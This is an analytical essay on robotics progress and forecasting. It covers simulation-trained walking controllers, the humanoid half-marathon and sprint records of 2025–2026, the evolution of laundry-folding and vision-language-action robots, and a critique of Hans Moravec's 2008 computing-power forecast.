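Atkeson and colleagues doubted that more tests in simulation would have helped them much, because real robots differ from their models in many ways. Friction changes with dust and leaking oil, signals arrive late, and supposedly rigid parts bend. They were discussing tests of finished software, whereas the method that later succeeded uses simulation to produce the controller and varies the simulated physics to deal with its inaccuracies.

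The controller is a neural network that takes in sensor readings many times a second and outputs a target angle for each joint. At first its outputs are nearly random, and the simulated robot falls over. A program scores each attempt, rewarding the robot for moving at the requested speed and penalising it for collisions and jerky movements. The program then adjusts the network to make high-scoring movements more likely. This trial-and-error method, called reinforcement learning, involves far more falls than any real robot would survive.

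Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated thousands of copies of the four-legged robot ANYmal at once on a single graphics processor. Each copy started on easy ground. It moved to a harder patch if it walked off the edge of its current one, and to an easier patch if it covered less than half the required distance. As the patches got harder, steps rose from 5 to 20 cm and slopes rose to 25 degrees.

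They also varied the physics. Each copy had a different amount of friction under its feet and random errors in its sensor readings, and was shoved every ten seconds. A network trained in a single simulation can come to depend on its quirks, so training on thousands of variations forces the network to learn movements that work in all of them. If the real robot's conditions are within the range of those variations, the same movements should work there too.

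Training took less than four minutes for flat ground and 20 minutes for rough ground, whereas earlier projects had needed between 12 and 120 hours. About 4,000 robots each contributed half a second of experience to each of 1,500 updates, so the 20-minute run included about five weeks of practice in total. The trained controllers then worked on the real ANYmal. Faster training also lets a team try many more ideas, which probably helped the whole field to speed up.

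Walking suits this method because a simulator needs only a few numbers to describe a leg and the ground, and a program can easily detect whether a robot has fallen. In Understanding AI (2026), the robotics executive Brian Machado said dancing is relatively simple because "the floor doesn't do anything". The full range of objects a robot might handle is much harder to simulate, because objects move and change shape when touched, and a pillow reacts quite differently from a glass of water.

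The method now works for fast humanoids. In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on nearly 33,000 simulated robots for about 15 hours, using recordings of human movement to guide its style. They then transferred it without further training to a 1.8-metre humanoid, which ran 100 metres in 14 seconds without using cameras.

### The races of 2025 and 2026

Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoids in April 2025. Twenty-one robots started and six finished (Mukherjee, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, 2026). China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) adds that operators had to guide the robots throughout. If a robot was equally likely to drop out at any point, the robots averaged about 17 km per failure that ended a run.

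A year later, 105 teams took part and the winning time fell by more than two-thirds. Lightning, a robot from the phone maker Honor, finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds. Sprint times improved almost as much between the World Humanoid Robot Games of August 2025 and August 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-marathon, winning time | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s |
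| Average speed | 2.2 m/s | 7.0 m/s |
| Steering in the half-marathon | all by remote control | about 40% autonomous |
| 100 metres, best time | 21.50 s | 8.64 s |
| Average speed | 4.7 m/s | 11.6 m/s |

The half-marathon winner steered itself. According to The Straits Times' *Droids ran a half-marathon this weekend in record time* (2026), another Lightning robot finished sooner, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but a person steered it by remote control. The organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised this one to 57 minutes 59 seconds. The remote-controlled Lightning had also crashed into a barricade within 200 metres of the finish, and people had helped it up. Teams could change batteries along the way. A human runner who needed this much help would not get a record. Several robots also overheated, tripped over kerbs or veered off the course.

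The fastest 100-metre time by a humanoid robot fell during the Games. Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026) reported the first run faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds, on 22 August, and gave the previous year's best as 21.50. (A later Global Times report put the 2025 time at "over 12 seconds", but Understanding AI also has it above 20.) Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, ran 8.86 seconds on 25 August and 8.64 in the final the next day. Several robots beat Bolt's time. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) lists three Tiangong robots from different teams that did so in the heats, and Honor's Lightning ran 8.94.

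The conditions suited the robots. Scott Walter, an analyst at a robotics investment fund, explained in Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) that the builders had removed hands, wrists and other joints to save weight, and that the sprinters could not stop without crashing. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) described how the robot hit a padded barrier after the 8.86-second run and fell with sparks flying from its waist.

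More than 40% of the events at the Games required robots to act without direct human control, so the sprinters may or may not have steered themselves. This matters less for a straight sprint than it would for most tasks, because steering along a straight lane is a small part of the problem. The balancing had to be automatic, since no operator could place a robot's feet several times a second.

Robots' stage performances improved too. At China's televised Spring Festival Gala in 2025, robots walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs. In 2026, Unitree's robots performed martial arts and backflips alongside people, without remote control. The routine was rehearsed, so the show provided evidence of agility but little evidence of how robots cope with surprises.

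### What the speed record measures

The record is worth taking seriously because almost everything about walking gets harder at high speed. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that balance, control, impacts and mechanical strength all become more challenging as speed rises. In 2015 humanoids fell over while moving slowly, and by 2026 several teams could make them sprint. That is fast progress, whether or not the robots are useful.

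Some of the progress came from better control. In March, *Chasing Autonomy* (Olkin, Compton and colleagues, 2026) reported a Unitree G1 humanoid running at up to 3.3 metres per second. In May, *SPRINT* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported a peak of 6 metres per second on the same model of robot. The comparison is rough, since Olkin and colleagues also wanted their robot to run for hundreds of metres and avoid obstacles outdoors. But because both teams used the same model, most of the difference probably comes from the software and the teams' different goals.

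Motors and body design also matter. Huang and colleagues applied the same training method to a second, smaller humanoid, which ran 100 metres in 22 seconds, about the same as the 2025 record. Their faster robot was using about 99% of the available torque at its hips and knees, and it ran faster in simulation when they raised the torque limits. So part of the improvement from 21.50 to 8.64 seconds probably came from stronger motors and lighter bodies, and a forecaster should not count all of it as progress in control.

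The record is a poor basis for extrapolation, though no worse than the desert race. Average speed over 100 metres rose by a factor of 2.5 in a year, which is a doubling every nine months. At that rate, the winner in August 2028 would run at about 260 km/h. Speeds over a longer period hardly form a trend either, because they depend so much on the conditions. Raibert's laboratory robots had reached 6 metres per second by the 1990s, BigDog briefly reached 3.1, and in 2012 Boston Dynamics' four-legged Cheetah ran at 12.7, slightly faster than Bolt's top speed. But Cheetah ran on a treadmill, with an outside power supply and a boom to keep it centred.

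Speed is also a poor guide to reliability. Huang and colleagues shoved their simulated robot hard, 50 times in each direction. Running at 5.5 metres per second, it always recovered, but at 6.5 it recovered from only 56% of backward pushes and 72% of sideways ones, because its motors had no strength to spare. A builder trying to set a record has good reason to run a robot near the limit of its motors, but a customer would want to stay well below it.

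The record is even weaker evidence about useful work. Zhao Mingguo, a robotics researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out after the half-marathon that cars are already faster than people. Hong thought it mattered more whether a robot can stop safely, notice an unexpected obstacle and carry on after a mistake. A race on a cleared track hardly tests these abilities, which are closer to what the Marines found missing in Spot. However, Honor's Du Xiaodi suggested in indy100's *China's humanoid robot smashes half marathon world record* (2026) that the robot's liquid cooling and sturdier structure could be useful in industry.

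A forecaster should therefore ask whether the limits of robot legs are what keeps robots from doing a particular job. They often were for inspecting a site with stairs or carrying supplies over rough ground, so the progress since 2015 is a good reason to expect robots that do those jobs sooner. Most jobs in a house or factory also require the robot to pick things up, and the record doesn't show progress on that because the sprinter had no hands.

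## Robot hands and household chores from 2009 to 2026

In well-known demonstrations at the end of the 2000s, a robot hand in Tokyo dribbled a ball, a robot in California plugged itself into the wall, and another folded towels it had never seen before. By 2026, robots running one kind of software could fold shirts, spread peanut butter and make coffee. It is harder to tell how often they succeed and whether they can do so in an unfamiliar kitchen.

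### A fast hand, a wall socket and a towel

Masatoshi Ishikawa's group at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand to move faster than a human one. *High-speed Robot* (Ishikawa, Namiki and colleagues, 2011) describes a three-fingered hand, weighing about 1 kg, whose joints could turn 180 degrees in a tenth of a second. It caught a raw egg, spun a pen and knotted a rope. It could also toss a mobile phone and catch it in a new position. *Dynamic regrasping using a high-speed multifingered hand and a high-speed vision system* (Furukawa, Namiki and colleagues, 2006) had proposed changing grip by throwing and catching the object, because robot hands were slow to change their grip while holding on to it.

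The hand relied on cameras that took 1,000 images a second. A ball moving at three metres per second travels only 3 mm between these images, compared with 10 cm between images from an ordinary camera, which takes about 30 a second. The controller received about 100 images while the hand was closing, so it could correct the catch as it happened. Cameras alone were not enough for tying the knots, so Yamakawa, Namiki and colleagues added touch sensors in *Knotting Manipulation of a Flexible Rope Using a High-speed Multifingered Hand*.

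When Hizook (2009) posted a film of the hand, readers began extrapolating. One was struck that robot hands had gone from clumsy to superhuman without first being as good as ours, and thought this made the idea of a singularity easier to grasp. Another replied that each skill had probably taken weeks of programming. A third wondered how many phones the hand had dropped before the successful take, which was a good question because Ishikawa and colleagues list the feats without success rates.

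Yamakawa Lab (2026), which continues this research in Tokyo, still presents a hand with the same top speed and a camera system that takes the same 1,000 images a second. A forecaster who measured progress by finger speed would have seen almost none in 17 years, although other robots learned to do chores with slow, two-fingered grippers during that time.

The PR2, a robot from the California company Willow Garage, could plug itself in. *Autonomous Door Opening and Plugging In with a Personal Robot* (Meeussen, Wise and colleagues, 2010) describes how it used lasers and cameras to find its way around an office, open the doors and locate the sockets. Its arm gave way slightly when the plug touched something, which made up for small errors in the camera data.

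The office made the task easier. It met accessibility rules, so there were no stairs or round doorknobs, and the engineers had programmed the robot to skip locked doors and try another socket (Popular Science, 2009). Hizook reported that early versions needed a checkerboard pattern on the plug and worked only with orange sockets, although the team soon extended them to others. A robot at Johns Hopkins University had plugged itself into wall sockets in 1960, so the feat was a poor measure of how fast robots were improving. It was new, however, for a general-purpose robot to do it, using software that other laboratories could build on.

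A Berkeley student, Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, and his supervisor, Pieter Abbeel, used a PR2 to fold towels. The robot picked a towel from a heap, held it up and turned it to look for corners. The software found corners by matching points between pairs of images and working out the towel's three-dimensional shape. Abbeel explained in the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011) that each match took two or three seconds and the robot needed so many viewpoints that finding one corner could take five minutes.

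The towel robot has the best evidence of the three. It folded all 50 towels in single trials, then a pile of five, and it had seen none of them before. If its true success rate had been below 94%, the chance of 50 successes in a row would have been less than 5%. But it took 20 minutes per towel, according to NPR's *Robots are really bad at folding towels* (2015). The film ran at 50 times normal speed, as Torrone pointed out in *Towel folding robot*, so 20 minutes of work lasted 24 seconds on screen.

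The researchers wrote that robots' abilities outside carefully controlled settings were limited, according to TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Achieve Breakthrough With Towel-Folding Robot*. Eric Berger of Willow Garage, which shut down in early 2014, was excited that the project had needed a graduate student with limited equipment rather than a multibillion-dollar programme. He expected personal robots to be the next big change in how people get things done.

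### From twenty minutes to two

Abbeel's group soon found a quicker way to handle laundry. The robot starts with a long list of hypotheses about which garment it is holding and by which part. It measures only the lowest point of the hanging cloth and, when holding it with both grippers, its outline. The robot uses a model of how cloth hangs to predict how the garment would look under each hypothesis, and discards those that don't match. It then takes hold somewhere else and repeats the process until one hypothesis remains.

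NPR reports that by 2015 the Berkeley robot could fold a towel in a minute and a half, though it could still fail to handle a bundled-up sock. The towel time had fallen from 20 minutes in five years, halving every 16 months. If that rate had continued, a robot in 2026 would fold a towel in about a third of a second.

Speed did not keep improving like that, and there was little reason to want it to. The robot in *SpeedFolding* (Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues, 2022) took just under two minutes to fold a garment, but it started with the garment crumpled and could handle clothes of different shapes. Other systems with high success rates had needed 10 to 20 minutes. The robot succeeded 93% of the time, so it would still fail on one or two garments in a load of 20.

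SpeedFolding used a neural network to smooth a garment and a conventional program to fold it. From an overhead photograph, the network chose an action, such as flinging or dragging the cloth, and where the two grippers should take hold. It learned from 4,300 actions, some labelled by people and others tried by the robot and scored by how flat they left the cloth. Once the garment was smooth enough, the program folded it along lines a user had specified. The method assumed a flat, empty table and a garment that stood out against it.

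Time per towel was therefore a useful measure for only a few years. A household would gladly accept a robot that takes two minutes per shirt if it can deal with everything in the basket. Forecasting such a robot requires tracking the range of objects and places a robot can handle, which is much harder to express as a number.

### How a vision-language-action model works

SpeedFolding could only fold clothes. Most of the recent household demonstrations use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Google DeepMind introduced the term in 2023 with its RT-2 model. By the company's own figures, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of tests involving unfamiliar objects, surroundings or instructions, compared with 32% for the previous model.

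Developers begin with a network that has been trained on text and pictures, mostly from the web, but can't yet move an arm. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains that such a network has already learned what a teapot is and that someone might want to fill it with water.

People then supply the movements by teleoperation. An operator repeats an activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times while a computer records the images and the operator's commands. At 50 commands a second, three hundred 20-second demonstrations provide 300,000 examples of what to do next from only 100 minutes of recording.

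Training adjusts the network until its movements resemble the operator's. It can't simply average the demonstrations. If an operator sometimes reaches round a cup to the left and sometimes to the right, the average movement knocks the cup over. RT-2 avoided this by dividing each movement into 256 possible values and choosing among them as a language model chooses words. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, used a method called flow matching for π0, the model it released in 2024. Let *A* be the next second of demonstrated movement and *ε* a set of random numbers of the same size. The training program mixes them,

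*x* = *sA* + (1 − *s*)*ε*,

where *s* is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives *x*, *s*, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict *A* − *ε*, which is the direction from the random numbers towards the demonstrated movement. To control the robot, the software starts with new random numbers and changes them in ten small steps, each in the direction the network predicts. Depending on where it starts, it ends with a reach to the left or a reach to the right, and rarely with one through the cup.

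The robot carries out some or all of that second of movement, takes new images and repeats the process. Small mistakes can accumulate because a slightly misplaced towel may look unlike any towel in the demonstrations. *SimEX* (2026) uses towels as a test for this reason. The result depends on where the robot grips the towel, how it drags the cloth and any error in an earlier fold. The paper describes a large gap between its practice environment and the real one.

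Researchers still allow for clumsiness when they score robots on handling towels. *FASTER* (2026), a paper on making vision-language-action models react in real time, gives full marks for grasping both sides of a towel at the first attempt and half marks for succeeding within five attempts. Some of this leniency is sensible, since a robot in a home could also try again, but a good score doesn't imply that the robot had no failed attempts.

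### Results from 2025 and 2026

The companies that build these models have published the most impressive results. They chose the tasks, ran the tests and reported the figures in this table themselves.

| Company and date | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, March 2025 | Six long tasks, including packing a lunch box and folding paper | 79% average success, and 100% for the lunch box |
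| Physical Intelligence, April 2025 | Tidying kitchens and bedrooms in three homes absent from the training data | Completed chores with many steps, with some failures |
| Figure, June 2025 | A humanoid sorting packages, filmed for an hour | About 4 seconds a package, with 95% of labels facing the scanner |
| Physical Intelligence, November 2025 | Making espresso drinks, and folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home | 13 hours of coffee and over two hours of laundry |
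| Figure, November 2025 | Loading metal parts at a BMW factory for 11 months | Over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours |
| Figure, January 2026 | A humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher | One four-minute run without help |

Google DeepMind's 79% success rate came from specialised versions of its Gemini Robotics model, trained on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each task. This is a good result for work that involves many steps, but about a fifth of the attempts still failed in the company's own laboratory.

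Physical Intelligence's April test is more informative about homes. Its model, π0.5, learned from about 400 hours of mobile robots working in roughly 100 homes, along with a much larger amount of other data. The company varied the number of training homes and found that, with about 100, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. This is the most encouraging result in the table for household robots, because earlier robots usually needed a familiar room. However, the chores were fairly forgiving, since a robot can put a plate in a sink in many acceptable positions.

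For the November test, Physical Intelligence let its robots learn from their own attempts. Operators took over when a robot was making a mistake, and a second network estimated how likely each attempt was to succeed. Training then favoured actions that raised this estimate. The company says this more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs, and it reports success rates above 90% for most of them. A robot with a 90% success rate would still get one drink in ten wrong. The thirteen-hour demonstration was long, but much shorter than the six months of trouble-free operation that Moravec's customers had wanted.

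At four seconds a package, a Figure robot that leaves 5% of the labels facing the wrong way makes about 45 such mistakes an hour. At BMW, Figure's robot loaded about 72 parts an hour, and the company's target was to place more than 99% correctly. A robot that only just met that target would misplace a part about every 80 minutes. A factory can tolerate such mistakes if a worker is nearby, but someone who bought the robot to avoid doing the work might not.

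### Holson's fifteen challenges

In September 2025 Holson published a test that the companies hadn't designed, a set of 15 challenges for humanoid robots. He demonstrated the challenges himself in a silver bodysuit. They included opening a door with a round knob, using a key and hanging up a dress shirt. He chose them partly as a prediction. He expected robots to complete a few of the easiest within a month or two, the harder ones over the next six months, and the most difficult in a year or a year and a half.

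Scientific American reports that within about three months, a Physical Intelligence robot had completed 11 of the 15 tasks, including washing windows, spreading peanut butter and using a dog-poop bag. A robot from another company, Sunday Robotics, rolled matched socks. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought useful home robots were at least 15 years away and now says they are at least six years away.

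A working roboticist's published prediction is better evidence than a blogger's surprise, because the roboticist wrote down the tasks before seeing the results. It shows that experts can underestimate robots too. But the challenges tested whether a robot could do each task at all, which is the easiest kind of result for a company to get by concentrating on a task. Physical Intelligence reported that its robot succeeded in about half of its attempts across the challenges. At that rate, a robot has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

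Holson himself warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. His revised estimate is less of a change than it sounds, since both the old and new numbers are minimums. He had expected even a plausible demonstration of useful work in a home to take much longer. When the demonstrations arrived early, he removed those years from his estimate, but he still expects a long wait before a robot is reliable enough to sell. He compares this with Waymo, which was driving on public roads in 2009 but didn't sell him a ride until 2024. If home robots took as long from their first convincing demonstrations in 2025, they would arrive around 2040. To arrive in six years, they would have to go through the same stage more than twice as fast.

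### Whether robots can manage without touch

Shortly after Holson published his challenges, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots would not become dexterous by learning from video. He calls the idea that humanoids will match people at manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks works with Holson at Robust.AI, which sells wheeled warehouse robots and so competes with humanoid companies for investors, but his argument should still be judged on its merits.

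He begins with the great successes of machine learning in speech, images and text. In each case, he says, engineers had first put the data into a form that preserved what people need. For example, telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech, and learning systems could use their methods. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a film of a hand records none of their signals.

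Brooks illustrates this with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long, but she still lights one. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks draws. It shows that touch makes a delicate job much quicker and easier, but not how many household jobs are impossible without it. Even with numb fingertips, the woman could feel forces through her muscles, which a robot with only cameras cannot do.

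Results since then count against the strongest version of Brooks's argument. He had quoted Holson's list of what limited robots that learn from demonstrations: no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 cm. Robots can fold towels despite these limits, but Holson had expected that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. When he visited Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots did everything with cameras.

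A camera can measure some forces indirectly. Physical Intelligence and Sunday Robotics put one on the wrist, close to the fingers, where it can see soft fingertips and other objects bend. Suppose a rubber fingertip bends one millimetre per newton. If the camera can detect a bend of 0.2 millimetres, the robot can detect a force of 0.2 newtons, about the weight of 20 grams. When the robot spreads peanut butter, it can see the knife bend and the bread squash.

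This works only where the camera can see. A person can find a key among coins in a pocket, and Holson says nobody yet knows how a robot should do that. Images may also arrive too slowly to catch an object that is starting to slip, whereas touch receptors in human skin respond to tiny vibrations. So Brooks is probably right about jobs that involve hidden surfaces or a sensitive grip, but wrong if he means that cameras cannot support a broad range of chores. Companies seem to be adding touch sensors in case cameras are not enough. Figure put them in the fingertips of the humanoid it unveiled in October 2025, and said they could detect three grams.

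Brooks also argues that no hand with jointed fingers has been strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. The results don't address this argument, because most of Physical Intelligence's robots have two-fingered grippers. The robots' success does suggest that many chores don't require humanlike hands, which helps people who want chores done but weakens the case for building humanoid robots.

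### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist and co-author of SpeedFolding, is more worried about the quantity of data. He argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and that nothing comparable exists for robots. A person reading 240 words a minute without sleep would need about 80,000 years to read ten trillion words, which is similar to his estimate.

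Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, or 14 months, which is nearly 90,000 times less. Another start-up, Generalist AI, said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours, or 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Closing the remaining gap would take about 12 doublings. At the company's stated pace, the next doubling would take roughly six months. If the total kept doubling every six months, the gap would close in about six years. If the company instead kept adding 10,000 hours a week, it would take nearly 1,700 years. A forecaster could defend either calculation from the same announcement.

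The comparison treats an hour of reading as equivalent to an hour of robot work, without good reason. Vision-language-action models also learn much of what they need from text and images, so they don't need robot data to learn what a sink is. The π0.5 test suggests that ordinary tidying requires closer to hundreds of hours of robot data from varied homes than thousands of years, provided the robot can also draw on those other sources. If Goldberg's number were required for any useful generalisation, π0.5 should have failed in a new home.

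Holson's argument is stronger on breadth and reliability. He estimates that each step towards generality, such as from one table to many tables, takes about ten times as much data. Three such steps would turn a day of demonstrations into 1,000 days. A company could collect that much in ten days with 100 robots, but a home contains thousands of tasks, and each demonstration needs an operator. A robot that copies a teleoperator will also usually be no better than the teleoperator. Training the robot on its own attempts, as Physical Intelligence did, can overcome this limit, but it requires many failed attempts in the real world.

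Goldberg's remedy is to use conventional programming to make robots good enough for paid jobs, then have them collect data while they work. Waymo's cars have done something like this. Factories and warehouses are the obvious places to start, because customers there may pay for a robot that does only one task. It is less clear how much data from sorting parcels would help a robot learn to make beds.

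### What the robots on sale do unaided

The household robots that work without help are still mostly vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, which don't need hands. The best-known humanoid for homes, 1X's NEO, went on sale in October 2025 at $20,000, for delivery from 2026. 1X said it would open doors, fetch things and switch off lights by itself. For a chore NEO can't do alone, an owner can book a 1X employee to operate it remotely, and 1X can then use the recording for training.

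When a Wall Street Journal columnist tried NEO before the launch, a human operator controlled it remotely for all the chores, and the robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Because a person was supplying the judgement, the slowness must have come from the robot's body, its sensors and the remote controls, and better artificial intelligence would not remove all of it.

Robots built for fewer tasks need less human help. Weave Robotics began offering a stationary laundry-folding robot to homes around San Francisco in early 2026. It does most of the folding itself, but employees correct its mistakes remotely, and it can't fold bed sheets. Waymo also has people occasionally guide its software remotely, but Weave's employees may move the robot's arms themselves. This help may not matter to a buyer who only wants folded shirts, but it matters a good deal to a forecaster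 because the cost of the service depends on how many robots one employee can look after.

Factory humanoids do more work unaided, but within strict limits. Agility Robotics' Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia by November 2025, in an area kept clear of people. Figure's robot at BMW repeated one loading job. Michael Tam of the Chinese maker UBTech said in early 2026 that its factory humanoids were 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes. These robots are deployed, but switching one to a different job would usually require new training and tests.

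The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) suggested that "their first destination may be the home". Many people would like help at home, but a robot there would have to deal with stairs, children and unfamiliar objects. A two-legged robot uses a lot of energy to catch its balance and falls over if it loses power, so Holson thinks a robot with arms on a wheeled base would be safe enough for homes much sooner. Such a robot could still fold laundry, although it could not climb stairs.

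## Hans Moravec's 2008 forecast from computing power

Hans Moravec based his 2008 forecast on measurements of computing power. Nobody had measured how well robots did housework over the years, so there was no trend in it to extend. Moravec thought that robots' arms and wheels were already adequate for manual work, and that weak computers were holding them back. If he was right, a forecaster could estimate when capable robots would arrive from how much computing a brain does and how fast computers were improving.

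### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because programmers had already made computers do a similar job. As he explained in Scientific American, a thin layer of circuitry in the retina looks for edges and motion in about a million tiny regions of the image, ten times a second in each. From his own work on robot vision, he reckoned that efficient software needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. A computer that matches the retina must therefore carry out

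1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second, an older measure of computer speed). The circuitry weighs 0.02 grams. A human brain weighs 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as much. If the whole brain does as much computing per gram as the retina, matching it takes 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded up to 100 million.

A home computer in 2008 ran at about 10,000 MIPS, so it fell short by a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. Closing that gap would take 13 years if speed doubled every year, 20 years if it doubled every 18 months, and 27 years if it doubled every two years. Moravec wrote that it would take 20 or 30 years, so he was evidently assuming one of the slower rates, even though he reported that computer speed had doubled yearly in the 1990s.

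His caution was justified, because figures from two versions of the article suggest that the yearly doubling was already over. Scientific American had published the earlier version in 1999, and both versions give the speed and price of a then-current Apple laptop. The 1999 model ran at more than 500 MIPS and cost $1,600, while the 2008 model ran at about 10,000 MIPS and cost $1,099. Speed per dollar had therefore risen at most 29-fold in nine years, or doubled every 22 months.

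### A ladder of animals

Moravec expected useful robots to arrive before human-level computers. He described a series of robots whose computing power would match that of progressively larger brains.

| Comparable animal | MIPS | What the robot could do | When home computers get there, doubling every one to two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guppy | 10,000 | Find its way reliably through unfamiliar buildings | 2008 |
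| Lizard | 20,000 | Almost any simple chore, once programmed for it | 2009–2010 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | Learn on the job from rewards and penalties | 2011–2015 |
| Monkey | 5 million | Rehearse tasks in a simulation before doing them | 2017–2026 |
| Human | 100 million | Reason and generalise | 2021–2035 |

Moravec expected robots with lizard-level intelligence by 2010. They would be as big as people and would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He expected robots with human-level intellect by 2040.

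The speeds in the table come from Moravec's retina calculation, but the chores do not. Nothing in that calculation implies, for example, that a machine with a lizard's computing power could take out the garbage. Moravec had better evidence of what a machine with a guppy's computing power could do. Seegrid, a company he had helped to found, had sold its first dozen warehouse vehicles by late 2007. They ran at about 5,000 MIPS, used four cameras and learned a route when a person walked them through it once, although following a known route is easier than exploring an unfamiliar building.

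He based his belief that computing set the pace on past progress. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compared achievements in computer vision with the power of the machines that ran them. At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, at 10 it could follow complicated patches of grey, and at 100 it could follow a road. He also argued that AI researchers had been stuck at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because they moved to cheaper machines while computing in general improved 100,000-fold. He therefore thought the failed predictions cited in the outside view were a poor guide to the decades ahead, because they came from decades in which researchers' computers had barely improved.

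In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) pointed out that Moravec's examples of vision, speech, handwriting and chess came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought slow computers limited progress there. Those researchers had instead chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Progress in Moravec's fields would therefore track computer speed even if progress elsewhere did not.

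### How the estimate moved

Moravec had been making this forecast since the 1970s and kept changing the numbers. He describes the changes candidly in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| Date of estimate | Operations a second to match the brain | Machine he had in mind | When it would exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
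| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

At first Moravec counted switching operations in the brain. In the mid-1980s he turned to the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons. Later he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The change raised the total tenfold.

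Moravec's forecast slipped from 1984 to 2030, mostly for innocent reasons. The computing requirement rose a hundredfold, which accounts for between six and seven doublings of computing power per dollar. The price of the machine he had in mind fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, which accounts for more than 20 further doublings. In 1974 he had imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, but nobody paid for one, so he had to wait for the same power to become affordable.

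One of Moravec's early forecasts came true. In the late 1970s he expected a supercomputer to reach a trillion operations a second in about 20 years, and by his account the largest ones could do several trillion by 1998. No human-level machine resulted. He could reply that physicists were using those computers for simulations, but by then he had also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power, so by his new figures the supercomputers were too weak whatever they were used for.

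The changes between 1999 and 2008 are harder to excuse. In 1999 Scientific American put the guppy at 1,000 MIPS and the lizard at 5,000. By 2008 ordinary computers had passed both levels, and the new version raised the figures to 10,000 and 20,000. The figures for the mouse, monkey and human stayed the same, as did the dates of 2010 and 2040. Some of this was probably careless updating, since both versions give the number of commercial mobile robots in the world as 10,000, which is unlikely to have been correct in both years. Moravec had already predicted lizard-level robots for 2020 in *Robots*, a talk from before 2005, so the 2010 date in the 2008 article may be left over from the earlier version.

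### When the computers arrived

The prices and speeds of two machines give a rough check on the hardware forecast. In 2008 the Apple laptop provided about 9,100 MIPS per $1,000. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reports that in 2020 an Nvidia V100 graphics chip cost about $10,000 and performed about 100 trillion floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as multiplications) a second. If each operation counts as one instruction, which is only roughly fair, the chip provided 10 million MIPS per $1,000. That is 1,100 times the laptop's figure from 12 years earlier, or a doubling every 14 months.

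If the improvement was steady, $1,000 bought a lizard's computing power in 2009, a mouse's in 2012, a monkey's in 2019 and a human's in about 2024. $10,000 could have bought a human's by 2020. The hardware therefore arrived a little earlier than Moravec predicted in 2008. His mid-1980s forecast was also too low, because $10,000 in 2020 bought ten times the speed he had expected.

Graphics chips account for much of the difference. They do thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks, but they perform far worse on programs that must run one step at a time. They also have too little memory by Moravec's standard. He estimated that the brain stores about 100 million megabytes, one byte for each connection between neurons, and that a computer needs roughly a megabyte of memory for every MIPS. The V100 has at most 32,000 megabytes, about one three-thousandth of his estimate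 for the brain, so a forecaster who judged by memory would conclude that the human-level chip has not arrived.

Robots have advanced more slowly than Moravec forecast. In 2010 a household could buy a robot that vacuumed, but not one that also dusted and took out the garbage. In 2026 the humanoids on sale for homes still need remote operators for many chores. Moravec had expected robots with a guppy's computing power to eventually work in hundreds of millions of homes, but the research institute Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

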